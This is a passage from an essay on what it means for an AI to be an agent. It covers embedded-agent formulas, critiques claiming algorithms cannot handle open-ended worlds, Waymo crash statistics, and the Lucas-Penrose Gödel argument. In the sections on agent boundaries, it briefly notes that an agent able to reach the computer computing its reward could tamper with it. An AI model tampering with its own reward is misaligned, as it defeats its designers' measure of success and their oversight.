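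An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also have a new kind of dogmatic prior, under which any departure from its habits would mean that it lives in a universe without rewards. According to the paper, its ideal agents are incomputable, practical approximations will probably lack a grain of truth, and safe self-modification is still an open problem.

### Choosing the program instead of the action

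Orseau and Ring abandon the boundary altogether. They begin with an agent that proposes the next version of its own program, after which the environment decides what the next version actually is. They then let the environment carry out the agent's computation as well, so that the two steps merge into one. The best agent is

π* = arg max V(π₁), over all programs π₁ of at most l bits

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

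Here π₁ is the program the designers install, and πₜ is whatever occupies the agent's part of the world at step t. The sum runs over all possible values of πₜ, and ρ gives the probability of each, given what came before. The utility u measures how good the sequence is so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The formula contains no actions or observations, because these are now just physical events.

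With an accurate ρ, this formula handles the anvil correctly. Apart from a change of scale, a program that wipes the bench has a value of 10 and one that pulls the rope has a value of 5. Orseau and Ring give another example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent is a patch of cells containing a special pattern, its "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average. That patch may need to detect and avoid gliders, but it doesn't have to represent the utility function.

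No agent is best in every world that contains it, because a world that can read the agent's program can reward every program except that one.

Demski and Garrabrant object that the formula requires a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about the world from outside, which embedded agents can't do. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. Orseau and Ring themselves admit that we lack insight into ρ, which has to describe our own universe. These are fair criticisms of the formula as a guide to how an agent should think, but it still gives "the best program" a clear meaning, as bounded optimality does for a given machine.

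### Where the agent ends

Even with Orseau and Ring's formula, someone must decide which part of the world counts as the agent. They note that the boundary may blur or disappear after the first step. For instance, the heart pattern could drift away from the cells where it began.

The choice of boundary also matters for ordinary machines. If a whole robot is the agent, a broken arm is an injury and the camera image is an observation. If only the processor is the agent, the arm belongs to the environment and the observations are electrical signals. If the agent includes the programmer with the reward button, pressing the button is something the agent does to itself. The physical events are the same in each case, but the policy and what counts as tampering are different.

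In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) regard such boundaries as largely a product of how humans divide the world into objects. They point out that some formal definitions of an agent include thermostats and even soap bubbles. In their view, only living organisms, which produce and maintain themselves, are fully autonomous. They argue that describing language models in terms of beliefs and plans adds nothing to the mathematics of what the models compute, and recommend studying the dynamics of whole systems instead.

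Their criticism of psychological language doesn't affect the function picture, which makes no reference to beliefs and is meant to apply even to thermostats. Recent engineering gives little support to their suggestion that the agent framework holds AI back. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. A different framework might still have led to even better results.

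The boundary between an agent and its environment can be useful even if it is a matter of choice. Once someone has drawn it, what crosses it and what the agent does in response are matters of fact. A good boundary lets outside influences reach the agent only through the channels modeled as observations.

### The function needs a different domain

An agent's behaviour is still a single function of its history even if the agent modifies itself, as long as the environment influences its program only through observations. The same is true of an agent that learns.

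This function fails when the environment changes the agent in a way that bypasses its observations. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in one of two robots with the same program and the same history, the robots may then act differently. Averaging over such accidents would give a probability for each action, but these probabilities would depend on the environment as well as the agent. After the anvil falls, the agent has no outputs, but the original function still assigns an action to every history.

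When an agent is part of its environment, we can still define a function from the combined physical state of the agent and its surroundings to the probabilities of what happens next. We can also still use expected return, but to rank the programs that designers could install rather than the actions open to an agent outside the world. The familiar function from histories to actions is an approximation that works while the hardware is intact and the channels are secure. It is very accurate for a chess program on a well-guarded server, and much less accurate for an agent that can edit its own files or reach the computer that calculates its reward.

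## Whether an algorithm can cope with situations nobody listed in advance

To calculate an expected return, an agent needs a list of everything that might happen and how probable each item is, but no such list exists for everyday life. Some biologists and philosophers conclude from this that no algorithm can be intelligent in the way animals are, however well it performs on tasks people define for it.

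### Small and large worlds

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility theory one of its standard forms. He illustrated it with a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and the cook has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Action | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette |
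| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette |

Suppose an omelette is worth one point per egg and washing a saucer loses half a point. The saucer is best if the probability of a rotten egg is between 10% and 50%. Below that range the cook should use the bowl, and above it throw the egg away.

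This is a small world, because the table contains every state and action that matters. In a large world nobody can complete the table, because there is always another state to add. The egg might be hard-boiled, a guest might be allergic, or the stove might fail. Savage himself thought people could not plan even a picnic this way.

The cook could add a column for "something else happens" and give it a probability of 1%, but still couldn't calculate an expected return, because the value of using a saucer in that case depends on what happens. AIXI avoids this difficulty by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis. This in effect turns the large world into a single, very large small world, and it makes AIXI uncomputable.

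Expected return can still serve as a standard for judging agents in a large world, because a policy's return depends on what the environment does, whether or not the agent has thought of it. It is much less useful there for choosing actions.

### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty they called the frame problem. A programmer who describes a robot's world in logic has to state what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Otherwise the robot can't infer that the walls keep their colour when it moves a wagon. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, this could take 50,000 statements, nearly all of them recording that an action leaves a fact unchanged. Logicians now handle this version with a general rule that a fact stays true unless some listed action changes it.

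Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for a harder problem, how an agent knows what is worth considering at all. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working through them, having just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, stays outside the room identifying thousands of them to ignore.

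### Deciding what is relevant

According to Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, this problem separates living things from machines. Their argument has five steps:

1. Organisms live in a large world. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out what matters and so turn a vague situation into a definite problem.
2. No complete set of rules can do this.
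3. Algorithms only work within a framework of categories that a programmer has supplied, openly or implicitly.
4. All organisms, from bacteria to people, can pick out what matters.
5. Agency and cognition are therefore not fundamentally computation.

They give several reasons for step 2. The features that might matter don't form a definite set, because a scene can be divided into features in endless ways. Relevant features also have nothing in common. Thickness matters to a paramecium, which has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices it and needs a streamlined body. Finally, deciding which features to consider is itself a problem with too many options, so it seems to require an earlier decision about which options to consider, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't stop this regress, because an agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in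 before it can choose a suitable rule.

These are real difficulties for anyone writing a theory of relevance, but they don't show that no program can pick out what matters. The proof that the halting function is uncomputable starts from an exact definition of it. Jaeger and colleagues hold that relevance has no exact definition, so they can't give a proof of that kind. A program can also meet a vague standard. It may produce a good joke, for example, even though nobody can define one exactly.

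The lack of a common property isn't an obstacle either, since a program can treat different cases differently. The regress stops if the agent starts with a mechanism it did not choose. Jaeger and colleagues accept this for bacteria, which may classify things as good or bad because of what helped or harmed earlier generations. Training can similarly give a neural network such a mechanism.

López-Díaz gives a different reply in his review of *Naturalizing relevance realization*. He objects that the paper equates computation with a Turing machine following instructions in sequence. He prefers a broader definition that includes networks of machines working in parallel under rules that can change, and he concludes that life is "hypercomputational", meaning that it computes things no Turing machine can. On this view life still counts as computation, but an ordinary program couldn't do the same,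 which is the claim at issue here. Parallel operation by itself doesn't take a network beyond a Turing machine, because one Turing machine can simulate the whole network by taking its members in turn.

### Whether programmers have to supply the categories

Step 3 is true of Dennett's robots, whose designers wrote down every category. It is less clearly true of systems that learn. A network that learns from photographs receives only the brightness of each pixel, and it forms its own internal categories, such as wheels and shadows.

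Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, anticipate this objection and reply that designers still supply the framework implicitly by choosing the data, the algorithm and the measure of success. Without these choices, they say, a learning program would have no basis for selecting one pattern over another.

But the reply applies equally to animals. A retina has a fixed number of receptors, and evolution shaped both the wiring behind it and the things an animal finds pleasant or painful. So fixed inputs and a built-in standard of success can't confine the network to a small world unless they confine people to one too. Whether a system is confined depends on the range of concepts it can build from its inputs, and nobody has shown that this range is narrower for programs than for brains. The best models, for instance, worked out the unstated rules and goals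 of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Roli and colleagues also argue that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from its own history. A commenter in the forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* answers that a language model has plenty of internal history, in the weights it learned during training and the text it is working on. This is a good answer, because two models with different training respond differently to the same question, as two people with different pasts do.

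### Goals of one's own

Roli and colleagues argue that algorithms are limited because they have no goals of their own. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) contrasts them with living things. A cell makes its own proteins and membranes, maintains the conditions in which they can fold and fit together, and controls what enters and leaves. Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis. Because the process keeps itself going, staying alive is a goal that nobody gave the cell. A program's goals always come from a person, even if very indirectly. Jaeger predicts that language models will never set their own goals.

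Nothing can be relevant to a system for which nothing is good or bad. Jaeger and colleagues describe the relevance of a feature as a function of the organism's goals and of how the situation helps or hinders them. On that description, a system needs goals, but it doesn't matter where they came from. A rescue robot told to find survivors has as much reason to notice a faint knocking as a robot that somehow chose the job itself.

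Animals don't choose their most basic goals either, since their drive to survive evolved. Suppose an engineer writes one program and an unlikely accident produces an identical one. Only the first has a goal that a person gave it, but both behave the same way. The origin of a system's goal doesn't limit what the system can do, though it may affect whether the system has interests of its own or acts on its own behalf.

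The argument does identify a gap in the view of intelligence as a function. A function that selects the action with the highest expected return needs a reward, but it doesn't explain where that reward comes from. Jaeger and colleagues at least offer an explanation for living things.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli and colleagues add an argument about improvising. To stop a leaking ceiling, a person might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. Nobody designed any of these things for that purpose. The argument runs as follows:

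1. General intelligence includes the ability to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver also opens paint cans, wedges doors and scrapes off putty.
3. One use doesn't follow logically from another. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight can't deduce that its corners will crack a coconut.
4. An algorithm can only deduce consequences from the properties and relations built into it.
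5. Algorithms therefore can't improvise, and some of what organisms do is not computable.

Step 2 is plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to list every possible action in a table like Savage's. But an agent can handle cases nobody has listed. The school method of multiplication, for example, works for numbers nobody has written down.

Roli and colleagues themselves explain how a planning program could discover that an engine block can be used to crack coconuts. It would need the facts that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when hit against such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these facts mentions that use. With 100 hard-cornered objects and 100 breakable ones, the same rule yields 10,000 uses. So even if no use follows from any other, many can follow from general knowledge about shapes and materials.

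They answer that a use doesn't count as new if the program could derive it from what it already contained. This makes step 5 true by definition, and people don't meet that standard either. Someone who cracks a coconut on an engine block also relies on knowing that hard corners break things.

Another of their examples is a box of LEGO. The ways the bricks click together determine every possible combination, but a builder with sticky tape and a knife can make things that no list of bricks and connections covers. A program that represents the bricks as pieces with studs can't represent the cuts, while one that represents them as many tiny volumes of plastic can, to any precision its designer wants. But there are then far more shapes than the program can examine, so it needs a way to find the useful ones.

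They describe the same difficulty for a robot that tries to open a coconut by moving at random. If this takes several steps and none seems useful until the last, success is "blind luck". Suppose the robot needs five steps and has 20 possible movements at each. A random sequence succeeds about once in 20^5, or 3.2 million, attempts. If the robot can tell after each movement whether it has made progress, it needs about 100 movements on average. Without such feedback, a robot that knows nothing about coconuts is in a hopeless position, and so is a person who knows nothing about them. Both lack time and knowledge, which does not show that the problem is uncomputable.

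Step 4 uses "deduce" in two senses. A computer's rules determine its next internal state from its current state and input. But the things it learns about the world need not all follow from what its programmers knew, because it also receives new observations. The immune system, for comparison, builds receptors with randomly varied shapes and multiplies the ones that stick to an invader. This works even against molecules that no animal has met before, and a computer can use the same method of guessing, testing and keeping what works.

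Roli and colleagues have better evidence from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce evolution in simulations. In a program called Avida, digital creatures evolve into predators or parasites of one another. But they can eat only what the programmers set up as possible food, and such simulations tend to stop producing anything more complex after a while. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent trained in a closed simulation will be ready for the world outside. A robot, however, acts in the same world as people. Roli and colleagues deny that having a body helps, but their only reason is that the robot's control program still works by deduction, which brings the argument back to step 4.

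Roli and colleagues also claim that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found each light switch. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention in *Humanity's First Exam* that AI has since helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Either such progress doesn't require the kind of insight that Roli and colleagues have in mind, or algorithms can have it.

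### Systems that change their own variables

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from mathematics and physics. They consider Legg and Hutter's kind of definition too weak to describe even an insect, partly because it leaves out the way a predator actively watches and follows its prey. They prefer a standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, under which an intelligent machine must move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce. They argue that engineers can't achieve even this:

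1. Natural surroundings consist largely of complex systems, such as the weather, animals and people.
2. Complex systems have no fixed set of variables, follow no stable statistical pattern and behave differently in different contexts.
3. No mathematical model can represent such systems adequately, whether someone writes it by hand or a machine learns it from data.
4. Engineers can only build what they can model.
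5. Engineers therefore can't build a machine that copes with natural surroundings.

A fixed set of variables can describe a steam engine because its moving parts stay the same. A child who learns to swim, however, acquires ways of moving that no earlier description of the child included. Landgrebe and Smith give a school playground as an example of a system that lacks statistical patterns, because groups and games form and dissolve there for any number of reasons. The same argument applies to copying a human mind, because living things are also complex systems.

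The argument is weakest where step 3 connects to step 4, because the two steps use "model" for different things. Landgrebe and Smith point out that a neural network is an algorithm, so an exact mathematical description of the network exists. But that describes the machine, while step 3 is about descriptions of its surroundings. Engineers can have an exact description of a machine without having one of its surroundings. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without any model of the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. The standard that Landgrebe and Smith adopt comes from Brooks's paper "Intelligence without representation".

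Their argument also requires more accuracy than an agent needs. In a 2024 reply to a later book by Landgrebe and Smith, the philosopher William Rapaport objected that a perfect model of the mind may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. Herbert Simon similarly argued in the 1950s that people look for options that are good enough instead of the best ones. Landgrebe and Smith accept that models can approximate parts of a complex system. For many purposes, that is enough. A weather forecast is poor a month ahead but useful for tomorrow, and a driver who keeps watching the road mostly has to predict the next few seconds.

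Step 2 is also too strong if it means that past experience of complex systems is never a guide to the future, because bees learn from experience which flowers contain nectar. Natural surroundings must therefore be regular enough for animals to learn from, and Landgrebe and Smith don't show that machines can't learn from them too. They allow that suitable methods for machine intelligence might appear if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally, so Rapaport reads their case as showing at most that AI is impossible in practice with current mathematics.

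### Positions between the two camps

David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas accept part of this criticism without giving up on AI. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, first released in 2015, they object that the usual definitions of intelligence start with an agent, an environment and a goal that are already distinct. They see intelligence as the process that produces these distinctions. Their model is a child's mental development, in which many interacting parts gradually come to work together as one agent with its own values. A network of programs could in principle develop in the same way. The proposal addresses where goals come from, which Legg and Hutter leave out, but it lacks the single number they used to compare agents.

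López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, call their own position "computationally enactivist". Enactivists hold that thinking depends on a living body that maintains itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson think they are right that meaning comes from this self-maintenance, but too vague about the organisation it requires. They think supporters of the computational view are right to look for such an organisation, but wrong to treat the manipulation of symbols as sufficient. They distinguish four properties that other writers often run together:

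- **Autonomy** is the ability of a system to rebuild the parts and processes that keep it going.
- **Goal-directedness** is a tendency to maintain the conditions the system needs to survive.
- **Agency** means using expectations about the future to adjust how the system interacts with its surroundings.
- **Open-endedness** is the ability to change the variables and standards that define the system's own future possibilities.

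A driverless car, for example, predicts traffic and adjusts its speed, but it doesn't rebuild its own parts. It has something like the anticipation in the third property but lacks the first. López-Díaz and Gershenson want to measure each property, in artificial systems as well as organisms, instead of asking whether something is or isn't an agent. They also deny that having a purpose of its own is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. Measuring each property is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because it lets people find out which abilities require self-manufacture instead of assuming that they all do.

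### Driverless cars in San Francisco

Landgrebe and Smith thought engineers could not model some problems, such as driving a car autonomously through the dense traffic of downtown San Francisco. A flock of birds might fly low over the road while a child runs after a ball, or a confused pedestrian might stumble across in thick fog. They argued that no training data could adequately represent such scenes.

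Waymo now operates driverless cars in San Francisco and other American cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) and ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) report on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo's own, larger analysis covers 271 million miles, and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes its main result.

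| Analysis | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Insurance Institute, about 50 million miles | 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, or 68% fewer |
| Insurance Institute, Phoenix | 76% fewer crashes |
| Insurance Institute, Los Angeles | 71% fewer crashes |
| Insurance Institute, San Francisco | 35% fewer crashes |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | 82% fewer crashes with injuries |

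Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, cautions that such figures depend on the method of comparison, but the independent study also suggests an advantage for the cars. The advantage is smallest in San Francisco, the city that Landgrebe and Smith chose, possibly because its streets are harder for the cars or because people there drive more carefully.

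These numbers limit how much harm unlisted situations can have caused. If some kind of situation arose once every million miles and the cars injured someone every time, it would have caused 271 injury crashes, more than the total for all causes. In 271 million miles the cars must have met many scenes that nobody had listed, and they got through almost all of them without hurting anyone. They didn't need to understand each scene, because a car can stop for an obstacle without identifying it. Waymo staff can also advise a car remotely when it gets stuck, so the algorithm isn't solely responsible for this record.

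Stopping and waiting works less well on a freeway, and Waymo has had more trouble there. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt at the construction site and its cars hit nothing. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California halt was the second there that year.

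The cars can have a low average crash rate despite a weakness like this, because closures make up only a small part of all driving. But the failure gives little support to the arguments about large worlds, because construction zones are a familiar hazard that any engineer would list. The department complained that the cars kept entering them even after Waymo had taken corrective action, so the cars had trouble recognising or responding to a kind of situation their designers already knew about.

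### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested whether the best language models are reliable on simple tasks. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 new questions in families of four closely related variants. They based each family on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

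The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions, they averaged 86%. Some drop is unavoidable, because four answers that each have an independent 97% chance of being right will all be right only 89% of the time. The test also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers deliberately started from questions that had caused mistakes. But it does show that a model can solve a problem and then fail at nearly the same one, which matters to anyone who wants to use it without supervision.

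A failure of this sort cannot establish that algorithms are incapable of something in principle, because the next algorithm may succeed. A success can refute such a claim, but only if the people defending it have said what would count as a success. Landgrebe and Smith partly did this. They wrote that a machine capable of spontaneous, humanlike replies over a long conversation was "unreachable", and that learning systems do not generalise and would stay restricted to narrow tasks. These predictions were wrong, since language models now hold long conversations, and Kelly and colleagues credit them with breakthrough-level performance in mathematics, programming and science. Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that a conversation program would sooner or later fail in ways that people do not, and this prediction has fared better, given the mistakes about coffee mugs.

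Jaeger's claim is harder to test. He accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular cognitive tasks, but he counts this as mimicry, however good it gets. Roli and colleagues concede that observers may be unable to tell a sophisticated imitation from a true agent, and they defend their view by arguing that it explains more about living things, such as how they repair themselves. Test scores can't refute either view, but if a perfect imitation is possible, neither view gives a reason to expect that machines will do badly at anything.

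In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception in questions that most people find easy. To count mugs without steam, a model has to look carefully and get the same answer every time, but it needs no new categories or goals of its own. If large worlds defeated algorithms, we would expect errors to be concentrated in strange situations that call for a new way of seeing the problem, and to persist as models improved.

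## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not algorithms

The arguments about large worlds don't define relevance or improvisation exactly enough for a proof, but an older argument against algorithmic minds starts from a theorem. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, concluded from this that human mathematicians can do something no algorithm can. If they are right, a human's policy is not a computable function.

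### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are exact enough for a program to check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, has axioms such as "zero does not come after any number". A system is consistent if nobody can prove both a statement and its negation in it. The first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system F with a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements that nobody can prove or disprove in F (*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

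Gödel first turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Suppose 1 stands for the symbol "0" and 2 for the equals sign. The formula "0 = 0" then becomes 2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1 = 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a number too, and a program can check by arithmetic whether a given number encodes a proof of a given formula. Gödel used this to construct a sentence, G, which is true exactly when no number encodes a proof of G in the formal system F.

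1. Suppose someone could prove G in F. The proof would have a number, and checking that number is a finite calculation that one can carry out in F. So one could also prove in F that a proof of G exists, which is the negation of G, and F would be inconsistent.
2. If F is consistent, there is therefore no proof of G in F.
3. That is what G means, so G is true.

To show that nobody can disprove G in F either, Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

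The reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*. In an inconsistent system one can prove anything, including G, so G is false, because it states that it has no proof in F. One can also carry out this reasoning inside F, so a proof in F that F is consistent would give a proof of G. A consistent F contains no proof of G, so it also contains no proof of its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

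### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, applied the theorem to people roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician can prove exactly the same arithmetical statements as some machine.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. The mathematician can construct the Gödel sentence of F and see that it is true.
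4. The machine can't prove this sentence, because there is no proof of it in F.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine can't, which contradicts the supposition.

Since the argument applies to any machine, Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but that would create a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever by some rule has a Gödel sentence that the rule does not add. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes Lucas's later explanation that being better than a given machine in one respect is enough to make the mind different from it. He did not claim that minds are better than machines in general.

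Almost all the controversy is about the third step. The mathematician has to know which system F is to construct the Gödel sentence, and she has to know that F is consistent to see that the sentence is true.

### Whether mathematicians know that they are consistent

Hilary Putnam raised an objection about consistency to Lucas before the paper appeared. The mathematician can prove that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. She has an advantage only if she knows that F is consistent. But F is supposed to match her own powers, and if it does, the second incompleteness theorem prevents her from proving that F is consistent.

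Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would accept every statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. But a machine might never come across its contradiction, or it might be programmed to withdraw a claim when it finds one. The history of logic also gives little reason to be confident that people will notice contradictions in their own beliefs. Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms for arithmetic that seemed plainly true to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction.

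Lucas also pointed out that one can sometimes prove a system consistent from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic in 1936. But Gentzen's proof relies on a principle that goes beyond Peano arithmetic, so one has to trust that principle, and a mathematician can't step outside all her beliefs to check them. Lucas finally argued that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. Perhaps we do, but the assumption could still be false.

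A mathematician who accepted the Gödel sentence of every system she was shown would soon be wrong, because the Gödel sentences of inconsistent systems are false. She has to tell which systems are consistent, and no algorithm can do this in every case. Lucas would have to say that people can, which assumes what he set out to prove. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, turns this problem into general theorems, which imply that Lucas's own arithmetic would be inconsistent.

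Turing said in a 1947 lecture that theorems about machines that never make mistakes don't limit the intelligence of machines that sometimes do.

### Whether mathematicians know which system they are

Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that a system equal to a human mathematician might be too complicated for anyone to identify. People understand Peano arithmetic well enough to construct its Gödel sentence, but it doesn't follow that they could do the same for a system equal to themselves. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. If they were given the right system, they could construct its Gödel sentence mechanically, but they would still need a reason to believe that it was the right system and that it was consistent.

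Benacerraf's objection leaves open the possibility that each of us is a machine without knowing which. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson later proved that this possibility is coherent, using a formal theory with symbols for what an ideal mathematician can prove. The theory remains consistent if we add that she is a machine, and even if we add that she knows she is one. It becomes inconsistent only if she also knows which machine she is. According to Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), the theory seems to include everything that Lucas and his allies assumed, so no argument from those assumptions can establish their conclusion.

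Solomon Feferman questioned whether anyone should equate a mathematician with a formal system. A formal system has a fixed vocabulary, while mathematicians apply a principle such as induction to any new concept. A mind could therefore follow a finite set of rules without its theorems matching those of any one formal system. The same is true of a program that learns from new books and conversations, because what it can prove depends partly on what it has read.

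### Penrose's second version

Penrose defended an argument like Lucas's in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he added a new one that doesn't require the mathematician to examine F and find it consistent. It runs roughly as follows, based on the summary in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*:

1. Suppose that F captures everything I can work out.
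2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. On this supposition F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added axiom "I am F".
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ should include everything I can work out on the supposition that I am F, so it should include this sentence.
5. By Gödel's theorem it doesn't, so the supposition is false.

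The weak point in Penrose's argument is the claim that we know our own reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in a 1995 review that this claim leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a machine. A short version of his argument uses the sentence "I can never establish this sentence". Suppose I know that everything I establish is true. If I established the sentence, it would be false, so I can never establish it. But then the sentence is true, and I have just established it. This reasoning doesn't assume that I am an algorithm. The contradiction in Penrose's argument may therefore come from the claim to know our own soundness, so it doesn't show that the supposition about F is wrong.

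C. H. Whiteley made a similar point against Lucas in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it. If being unable to assert a truth about oneself showed that machines are inferior, it would show that Lucas is inferior too.

Rapaport (2022) observes in *Will AI Succeed?* that no mathematical argument against the computability of thought has won general acceptance, whereas the proof that the halting problem is not computable has. This is fair, and it matters because Lucas and Penrose claimed to have something close to a proof.

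### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem, which was that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve. He called this a "mathematically established fact". By "the human mind" he meant an idealised mathematician with unlimited time who never makes mistakes.

For the proof, suppose this mathematician can prove exactly the theorems of some machine. She proves only truths, so the corresponding system is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can't prove that sentence, so neither can she, and she can't disprove it because it is true. So if she is equivalent to a machine, there is a problem she can never solve. Unlike Lucas's argument, this one doesn't require her to know anything about herself. Koellner shows that the disjunction is provable in the same formal theory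 in which Lucas's conclusion is unprovable.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and can solve every mathematical problem. But he thought that proving this would require resolving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. The sentence "I can never establish this sentence" raises a paradox of the same kind.

The idealisation limits what we can conclude from the disjunction about real people. A real mathematician proves finitely many theorems in her life, so a lookup table could contain them all, as David Boyer in effect objected to Lucas in 1983. Lucas replied that the question is what a person could do, not what she does before she dies. But nobody has a clear account of what a person would prove with infinite time and no errors, and Koellner, having worked through the whole debate, is sceptical of the terms in which it is conducted.

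### Penrose's search for incomputable physics

Penrose believes that physical processes in the brain produce the mind. If mathematical understanding is incomputable, at least one of those processes must be incomputable too. Known physics doesn't seem to provide one, so he looks for it in an unsettled part of physics, the transition of a quantum system from a combination of possible states to a single definite one.

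In standard quantum theory the outcome of this transition is random, and a program can calculate its probabilities. Penrose proposes that gravity causes the transition and that the outcome is neither random nor the result of an algorithm. According to *Penrose–Lucas argument*, he attributes the outcome to an influence built into the geometry of space and time at the smallest scale. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells.

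The proposal requires quantum states in microtubules to last long enough to affect a thought. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a microtubule's warm surroundings would destroy these states within about 10^(−13) seconds, which is far too soon. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the calculation and put the time many orders of magnitude higher. Even long-lasting quantum states would not be enough, because an ordinary quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine can, though it is faster at some tasks. The transition would also have to be incomputable, and there is no experimental evidence that it is.

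*A Note on the Lucas Argument* (Rucker, 2020) treats the logical argument and the speculation about quantum brains as completely separate issues. Refuting the argument indeed doesn't refute the physics, but the argument was Penrose's main reason for expecting incomputable physics in the brain, and without it there is little reason to look for such physics there.

### The AI proofs of 2026

While philosophers debated what ideal machines could prove, actual machines were poor at mathematics, but that changed quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them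 had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

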